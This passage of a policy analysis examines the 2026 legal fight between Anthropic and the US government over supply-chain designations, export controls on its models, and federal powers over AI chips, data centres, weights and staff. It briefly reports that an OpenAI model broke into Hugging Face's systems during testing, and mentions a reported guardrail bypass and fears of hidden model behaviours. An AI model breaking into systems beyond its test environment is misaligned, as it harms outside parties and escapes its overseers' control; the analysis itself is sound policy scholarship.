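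The formal notices, dated 3 March, were much narrower than the posts. The designation under section 3252 kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems but did not cover a contractor's private dealings with the company. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress had to pass a separate law in 2018 to impose a comparable ban on the Chinese company Huawei.

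Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations and used the press against the Pentagon. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

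Many agencies obeyed Trump's post, and the Treasury, the health department and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut off Claude within days. One of Anthropic's business partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

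### The California court strikes down the ban

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both posts and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of the order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

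Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main constitutional ground was that officials had punished the company for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the usage restrictions for two years, and the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason for the designation.

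The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not accept this, partly because government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever contract it signed. By that argument, Anthropic would have been a risk even if it had agreed to Hegseth's terms.

Her second constitutional ground was that Anthropic had no warning and no chance to respond. A response might well have made a difference, because Michael's main fear had no factual basis. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. The two usage restrictions were only promises in a contract. The government did not dispute this evidence and argued instead that a future model could contain a hidden flaw.

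Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went beyond the statute, and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon admitted making procedural errors. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to enforce the ban.

The government made its best technical argument at a hearing in July. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware. No test can rule out every hidden behaviour in a model, but this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.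 Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, and much of its evidence for that was the company's public criticism.

### The D.C. Circuit sides with the Pentagon

In the second case, however, which concerned section 4713, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while they considered it. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran, which they called "an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

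On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

The judges disagreed over whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 covers people who "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and so asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. On this reading, a company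 that openly limits how the military may use its product can be a supply-chain risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said of Anthropic, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). She thought Congress wrote the law for "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

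CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to put pressure on suppliers. The group has an obvious interest, but the concern seems fair. Many software licences forbid certain uses or let the seller suspend the service, and Katsas's definition of manipulation has no obvious exception for them. The majority's reading has some support in the text, because section 4713 refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary". The Pentagon must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security, although judges who defer to it on that question will rarely overrule it.

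Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court, and they were right about section 3252 but, so far, wrong about section 4713. The difference in wording can explain why one designation fell and the other stood, but not why Lin found a First Amendment violation while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted within the Constitution. Higher courts will probably have to settle that conflict.

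On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not responded by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

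The Pentagon has kept its ban throughout. A week after Lin's judgment, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). This was correct because Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them entirely would go further than a rule about the Pentagon's own supply chain.

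Meanwhile, other government agencies were starting to use the company's technology. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use it, according to news reports cited by Lin. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that the company might sabotage its own products.

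### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department can require a licence to export goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It normally does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an unpublished "is-informed" letter that takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used such letters fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking machines to particular Chinese customers.

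On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are essentially the same model. Mythos was for selected cybersecurity and scientific organisations, while Fable was the public version, with stronger guardrails. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it. This applied to foreigners in every country, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. American export law generally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

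American users also lost access, although the letter did not restrict them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card details and rough location, none of which proves nationality. The company would have had to check the citizenship of every user, including each employee of its corporate customers, before restoring anyone's access.

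Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told officials about a way around the models' guardrails that could let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the government's letter to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the weaknesses it had heard about were minor and common to other developers' models. Outsiders could not easily judge these accounts because the government did not publish the letter or its evidence.

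Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions, including operators of critical infrastructure, got access. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, and he kept the right to change the licence requirements. The letter did not mention Fable, which stayed offline for the time being. By November Anthropic was selling a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

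This was permission on the scale of control, and it went further than a normal export licence because it determined which Americans could use an American product. In return for the partial release, Anthropic made a promise about future releases, which officials had no general legal power to approve.

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone uses Claude over the internet, they send a question and receive an answer, while the model weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. In his letter, Lutnick treated this access as a "release" of controlled technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

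Mayer Brown's lawyers raise several problems with it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user gets no source code or technology, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

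A model also may not count as "technology" under the regulations, which define the term as information required to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not name one. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights but not the model as a service.

The letter's geographical reach is also hard to justify. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He used it to require licences for every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

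Lutnick also cited a 2018 statute that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a model that can find unknown software flaws fits that description fairly well. Officials could argue that the advisory opinions concerned ordinary programs, whereas a Mythos user can obtain working attack code that an exporter might otherwise need a licence to send abroad. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading, in which the department is worried about what these particular models can produce and claims no power over AI models in general. That reading would explain the controls on Mythos better than it explains a worldwide ban on Fable, unless Fable's guardrails really were easy to defeat.

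Lutnick's critics could also use the major-questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before officials claim a power of great economic or political importance. Endrias and Rozenshtein applied it to the supply-chain designation, relying on the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026. The argument may suit the June letter better, because the letter required licences for a whole category of online service without precedent, and the pending bill suggests that Congress had not yet decided the matter. However, only three justices in the tariff case rejected an exception to the doctrine for national security statutes, and Congress has deliberately given officials wide discretion in export law.

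Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued before Anthropic did. It asked a court to cancel the letter, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies, so Legion has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, not just that the decision was arbitrary, as Anthropic argued before Judge Lin.

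### A voluntary scheme with an example beside it

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Under the scheme, as described in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the NSA assesses a model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. Officials originally wanted 90 days, and industry objected. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a deadline for giving everyone else access.

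The administration says companies take part by choice. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and no company was legally bound to submit a model under it. OpenAI's Sam Altman briefly praised the order, and his company was asking for more oversight, including mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

Just Security's article argued that a mandatory version would quickly fail in court because the order cites no statute. According to the article, leading companies would join anyway because, as trusted partners, they could help write the rules, borrow some of the government's authority and keep smaller rivals at a distance. The Commerce Department's letter then relied on the export statute, which gave it the legal force that the order lacked.

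OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which it called a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider one. Altman was blunter and introduced the news with the words "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

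In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework that the order required, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is now "voluntary" in name only, because officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, though it says people across the political spectrum have described the scheme the same way. Its main concern is favouritism. With unpublished rules, it says, the president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

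The centre accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with public disclosure and judicial review. It therefore disagrees with the administration mainly about who sets the conditions and whether anyone can check them.

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused. A licensing law would make an unapproved release illegal, but OpenAI would have broken no published rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. Still, it had watched Anthropic lose its two best products overnight and could not know whether it would get a similar letter. "De facto licensing" is a reasonable description of OpenAI's release that summer. It describes the industry as a whole less well, because the evidence comes from two companies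 over a few weeks, and from models whose hacking abilities gave officials a real reason to worry.

### How a threat works before a court rules

Hegseth's threat in February did not achieve its direct aim, because Anthropic kept both restrictions. It had much more effect on federal agencies and contractors. Agencies dropped Claude because of a social media post that had no apparent legal basis for most of them. Contractors had little to gain from defending Anthropic's rights and could lose their own government work if they kept using Claude. Few would wait for a court to decide exactly how far Hegseth's post applied.

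The June letter put direct pressure on Anthropic. Exporting without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that ignores an order it thinks is illegal still exposes its staff to serious personal risk. Anthropic could negotiate while its models were offline, or sue and leave them offline for longer. Negotiation restored Mythos to selected users in 14 days, but left the government's legal theory untested in any dispute with Anthropic.

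Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public that year, which made a long fight with the government especially costly. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic, so officials could secure its cooperation with a request rather than an open threat.

Courts can weaken such a threat if they act quickly. Lin blocked the February measures after 27 days, before most of the damage Anthropic feared had happened, and the government later cited Anthropic's revenue growth that spring as evidence that it had not been harmed. Her final judgment took six months. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven to decide the other case, and that designation stayed in force throughout. A company that received an is-informed letter would have a harder time getting a quick injunction than Anthropic did in March, because it could not use the ordinary route for challenging an agency.

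## Which powers reach chips, data centres, models and staff

In 2026 officials pressured Anthropic through its government contracts and its foreign users. A frontier developer also depends on chips, data centres, electricity, cloud contracts and staff, and American law gives officials a different amount of control over each. Other companies own most of the physical assets, so an order that doesn't name a developer can still hurt it.

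### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It compares different chips by converting each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on how many simple calculations they can do per second. Google alone holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself.

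Google DeepMind can use its parent company's chips, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres around Memphis. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Both are reportedly interested in owning some, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI thinks their share may grow a lot within a few years.

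By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. The five largest had 28 percent of it. The largest was Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by New Carlisle in Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses, and Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses. A president trying to influence most of this compute would have to deal with only six or seven owners.

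### The powers layer by layer

The table gives the strongest power over each layer that officials could use now with a reasonable chance of being upheld in court. It leaves out untested seizure powers.

| Layer | Strongest available power | Degree of control | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rated order under the Defense Production Act | Direction | The Act does not bind factories in Taiwan, which make most advanced chips |
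| Data centres | Rated order for computing time | Direction | The government has to pay roughly the market price |
| Electricity | Emergency order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Direction | There must be a real shortage, and some sites generate their own power |
| Cloud contracts | Export licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Permission | The rule does not cover American customers |
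| Model weights | Rated order for use of a model already on sale; export licence for sending weights abroad | Direction over use, permission over export | Developers rarely sell the weights, and export law does not cover published ones |
| Staff | Export rules on what Americans and foreign employees may work on | Permission | Officials can stop people from working but cannot make them work |

Nvidia would have to put a rated order ahead of its other customers' orders. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, would have to do so only at its Arizona factories. Officials can therefore keep chips in the country more easily than they can get more made.

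The Institute for Law & AI mentions a suggestion that the government use rated orders to get priority on cloud computers in a crisis. Seizing a data centre would be harder, because the 1948 plant-seizure law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and computing time looks more like a service.

Electricity orders have so far made data centres run their backup generators during shortages. A 2025 Texas law also lets the grid operator cut off large new sites in a power emergency. Neither power would have much effect on a site with its own supply. Colossus 2 uses gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests the company may have chosen that side to get faster approval. State regulators who issue air permits may therefore have more influence over such a site's electricity than the energy secretary has.

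The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the cloud rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule controls the chips, and nobody disputes that shipping a chip abroad is an export. The Commerce Department therefore has firmer legal ground than it had in June, when it treated the use of Anthropic's models as an export.

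The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American companies can qualify for an exclusion, but the supplier must then report the sale. An American developer that builds a site in Malaysia could therefore avoid the licence, but the government would still have a record of its chips.

Some cloud contracts are easy to end without using any legal power. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX is a large government contractor. If officials asked it to give notice, Anthropic would have no order to challenge and might never learn of the request.

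*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the Act's reach over models depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways". A developer that sells access to a model would struggle to refuse a rated order for that access, but if officials demanded the weights, it could reply that it has never sold them.

Export law covers weights that a developer keeps private, but generally not software or data that someone has already published, so officials could not use it to recall an open-weight model. If they tried to stop a developer from publishing one, they would face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software on First Amendment grounds. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government may have a better argument for restricting weights than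 it had for encryption software, since no human can read weights.

For staff, one export rule requires Americans to get a licence before "supporting" certain foreign work, including some chip production in China. The rule defines support so broadly that an ordinary job can count. When the Commerce Department added the chip provisions in October 2022, the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Officials can also require a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. These powers can bar people from work but can't compel them to do it, and the Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts.

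The government has to recruit researchers if it wants them to work for it. Section 703 of the Defense Production Act lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service process and pay higher salaries. Section 710 allows the government to keep a reserve of executives for national emergencies, but the Institute for Law & AI found no active units and described the programme as something of a failure.

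### Invention secrecy and restricted data

Two laws from the early Cold War let the government control knowledge that private people produce. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency finds that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. The applicant can claim compensation. Anyone who breaks an order risks two years in prison. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

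This law fits AI badly because it takes effect only after someone files a patent application. Developers usually keep their best training methods as trade secrets, and nobody patents a set of weights. A company can avoid the law by not filing. Even a valid order would only restrict disclosure, so the developer could probably keep training models and selling access to them.

Officials have also backed down when researchers protested. In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within months, after his university objected publicly.

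The Atomic Energy Act's category of restricted data is much stronger. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court decided whether applying the rule to private work is constitutional.

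Congress defined restricted data by its nuclear subject, so officials cannot extend it to AI research in general. They could argue that a model able to explain a bomb's design contains restricted data in its weights. But that argument would cover only the model's nuclear knowledge, and a developer could respond by filtering a few kinds of answer. Anthropic built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2025 to flag worrying nuclear conversations. The model's ability to hack computers or help design a virus would remain outside the Atomic Energy Act.

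Congress could create a similar category for AI, and it would cover research ideas that the powers in the table barely touch. But enforcing it would be much harder than in the 1940s, when the US government employed or funded most of the people who knew how to build a bomb. Thousands of researchers in many countries, most of them in private companies and universities, now understand how to train large models.

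### Why physical assets are easier to reach

Data centres are relatively easy for the government to reach because they have fixed locations. A marshal can deliver an order there, an inspector can count the machines, and the owner cannot quickly move the building abroad. Congress also wrote most of these statutes between 1934 and 1950 with radio stations, steel and aircraft in mind, so words such as "materials" and "facilities" cover chips and data centres with little dispute.

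Officials can also pay for chips at a known rent and return them when an order ends, but they can do neither with weights. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up one or two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. If officials take a copy, the developer still has its own, and nobody can be sure afterwards that every government copy is gone. Frontier weights also have no open market, so a court would have to estimate their value from the cost of training or the profits the owner expected.

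Staff skills are even harder for the government to commandeer, because researchers can resign and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour except as punishment for a crime. In January 1944, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would have let the government assign civilians to war work, but Congress never passed one.

Control over hardware gives officials some control over weights and skills, since a model needs chips to run and researchers need them for experiments. This control is more useful for stopping work than for getting it done. Officials who took over a data centre without its engineers could switch off the machines, but they probably could not train a frontier model on them.

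### A tenth of Colossus 2 for 90 days

Suppose the Pentagon placed a rated order with SpaceX for a tenth of Colossus 2 for 90 days. No agency seems to have placed such an order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the site's IT power as 946 megawatts, a figure dated 6 November. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, a tenth of that, 94.6 megawatts, would power roughly 52,500 chips, which would provide about 113 million chip-hours over the 90 days.

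Both inputs need adjusting. The chip counts for each phase of construction in SpaceX's share filing add up to about 440,000, or 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip. A tenth of the site would then be 44,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site had also grown, to 1,246 megawatts by late November. These numbers are rough, since Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

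SpaceX's own contracts are the best guide to the rental price. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 (Fortune, 2026). Google's price is about $11.50 per chip-hour and Anthropic's is about $5.30, probably because Anthropic's larger order included older chips. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX had cut the rent it charged for recent Nvidia chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 by the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for the B300, one of the chips at Colossus 2.

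| Assumption | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost at $5.30 an hour | Cost at $11 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 946 MW site, 1.8 kW per chip | 52,500 | 113 million | $0.60 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 946 MW site, 2.15 kW per chip | 44,000 | 95 million | $0.50 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 1,246 MW site, 2.15 kW per chip | 58,000 | 125 million | $0.66 billion | $1.38 billion |

The middle row, at $11, is probably the most reasonable estimate for the example site. The government would pay about $1 billion, five times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The government could argue that Anthropic's contract limits what SpaceX may charge for a rated order, while SpaceX would point to Google's. About $500 million would depend on which contract sets the limit.

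SpaceX could not use the own-use exemption because it rents the computers out. Once it accepted the order, it would have to decide whose work to delay. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division as users of the site. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* also lists Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models.

Rated orders do not rank a supplier's ordinary customers, so SpaceX could take the chips from a rival and protect its own model, Grok. If it took all 44,000 from Anthropic, Anthropic would lose about 14 percent of the chips it rents from SpaceX. The Pentagon's order would then have harmed a company that the Pentagon has banned, even though the order did not mention that company.

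Anthropic presumably would not pay SpaceX for chips it did not get, but replacing them at $11 an hour instead of $5.30 would cost it about $540 million more. The Defense Production Act would protect SpaceX from a lawsuit over the delay, and the government would probably not have to compensate Anthropic either. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output, and a customer with a contract to buy steel below the market price sued for its loss. The Supreme Court ruled against the customer in 1923, holding that the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

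In late 2026 the order might not have displaced anyone, because the Pentagon could have rented what it needed. Parekh reported that Anthropic was handing chips back, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A rated order is worth the trouble when computers are scarce, which is also when it does the most harm to other customers.

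### Stopping a training run

In another invented case, a wholly American developer is training a model on 100,000 rented chips in Texas. Government testers conclude one evening that the unfinished model can already help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Officials want the run stopped by morning, but the developer disagrees and refuses.

| Power | Speed | Legal basis for a halt | Would it stop the run? |
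|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order for the same computers | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks | Weak unless officials need the computers | Only on those machines |
| Allocation rule under the same Act | Days | Broad wording, but no precedent for a halt | Yes, at the data centres it covers |
| Export-control letter | Hours | Weak, since training at home is not an export | No, but it could keep foreign staff away |
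| Asset freeze under IEEPA | Hours | Needs a foreign interest and a threat largely from abroad | Probably, because banks and landlords would obey |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Hours after a proclamation | Depends on an untested reading of "device" | Yes, since officials may close what it covers |
| Electricity order | Hours | None without a power emergency | Not at a site with its own turbines |
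| Plant seizure under the 1948 law | Days or weeks | None, since the law is for obtaining military goods | Yes, if a court allowed it |
| Federal Trade Commission lawsuit | Days at best, usually months | Needs likely harm to consumers | Yes, if a judge ordered it |
| Condition in a federal contract | Immediate if already in the contract | Good, but only for contractors | Only if the company wants to keep the contract |

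A rated order would cost about $26 million a day at $11 per chip-hour. If the Pentagon left the computers idle, it would be admitting that it had not bought them for defence work. The allocations power is better suited to stopping a company from using its computers, because officials could attach conditions to the use of the data centre. They could do this without asking for public comment first, as they did with the 2020 rule on mask exports. But that rule kept scarce goods available, whereas nobody else needed these computers. The power may also lapse in December.

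The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has reached settlements that made companies delete models built from illegally collected data. It can act before harm occurs, because its authority covers practices "likely" to cause substantial injury. But an unreleased model has no customers, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that commentators consider this law an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

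Contract conditions would have to be in place beforehand. The institute suggests that federal purchasing rules could forbid contractors to release an advanced model before a safety review, and could also bar them from dealing with companies that ignore the conditions. In 2024 it thought the second rule would probably survive in court. That now looks optimistic, since several courts had blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, partly for going beyond the purchasing law.

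The government could also ask a federal judge for an order without relying on a particular statute. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a railway strike, holding that the government may protect interstate commerce and the mail. A judge could issue a temporary order the same night, but would have to stretch the 1895 ruling to cover a computer program that had not yet harmed anyone.

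No federal statute lets an official order an American company to stop training a model because the model is dangerous. Congress has given such powers to regulators of other products. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, and the Food and Drug Administration can halt a clinical trial. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers report serious safety incidents, but it does not let the state stop a training run. For the Texas run, the fastest federal powers have a weak legal basis, and those with a stronger basis depend on a contract or an electricity shortage.

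A president might act anyway and argue that the danger justified it. Since Congress has not decided who may halt a training run, the case might fall into Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight". The steel case would give the developer a strong argument, but a judge who had seen credible evidence about the virus might be reluctant to let the run restart before a full hearing.

Officials would also have to check that the run had stopped. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, and training could resume from one of them in another data centre. Satellite pictures and power use would not show whether the run had stopped, because a large site can run many jobs at once, as Epoch AI points out. Officials would need the cloud company's records or someone inside the developer. In practice, they would probably start by asking the developer and its cloud company to stop the run, much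 as they asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, but this would work only if one of the two agreed.

### The same two cases with a designation

If the president designated AI as critical infrastructure before the order for a tenth of Colossus 2, almost nothing would change, because a military order already counts as national defence. The price, the grounds for refusal and SpaceX's choice of whom to displace would stay the same.

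Government lawyers could cite the designation in a close case, but SpaceX and its tenants could also cite it to ask why the government was disrupting computers it had just declared vital.

Designation would help officials slightly more in the case of the training run. The developer would have a lead agency that knew whom to call, and officials might hear about the danger sooner. But CIRCIA would not require the developer to report a dangerous ability that emerged in training, because its reporting duty covers only cyber incidents. Designation would not make any of the powers in the table faster or strengthen their legal basis, except that it would somewhat support a claim that an allocation rule protected national defence.

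The finding might even count against a halt. The 2001 definition concerns the harm that would follow if an asset stopped working, so the developer's lawyers could argue that the government had formally found that shutting down such systems would damage the country. Officials could answer that protecting an industry does not require letting every project in it continue, but they would still need a statute that allowed them to stop this one.

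## What state control does to AI safety

Even if officials could lawfully stop a dangerous training run, they would first have to know it was dangerous, and stopping it would not make the next model safer. People who want state control for safety's sake usually have one of two aims. One is to protect models from spies and saboteurs. The other is to make models behave safely, so that they neither cause harm nor help users cause it.

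The two aims overlap. A thief who copies a model's weights can retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses any request, and a saboteur can tamper with training so that a model misbehaves later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). Isolating the test computers better might have prevented the break-in, whatever was wrong with the model.

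| Power | Does it secure the model? | Does it make the model behave safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure designation | Yes, through intelligence and technical help | No |
| Demands for information under the Defense Production Act | Partly, by showing how a developer protects its weights | Partly, by showing test results |
| Rated orders | Hardly | No, and they might loosen its restrictions |
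| Title III money | Yes, if it pays for secure data centres | Only through conditions on the money |
| Foreign-investment review | Yes, against the investor | No |
| Export controls | Partly, by limiting foreign access | No, though officials can bargain for promises |
| Contract terms | Yes, if the buyer demands it | They can tighten or loosen restrictions |
| Emergency closure or seizure | Possibly, if officials guard the site | No, but it can stop the model |

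Most of these powers do more to improve security than to improve how models behave. Officials know roughly what a secure building requires, but nobody fully knows how to make a model behave reliably, so ordering developers to do it would not achieve much.

### Keeping weights from foreign spies

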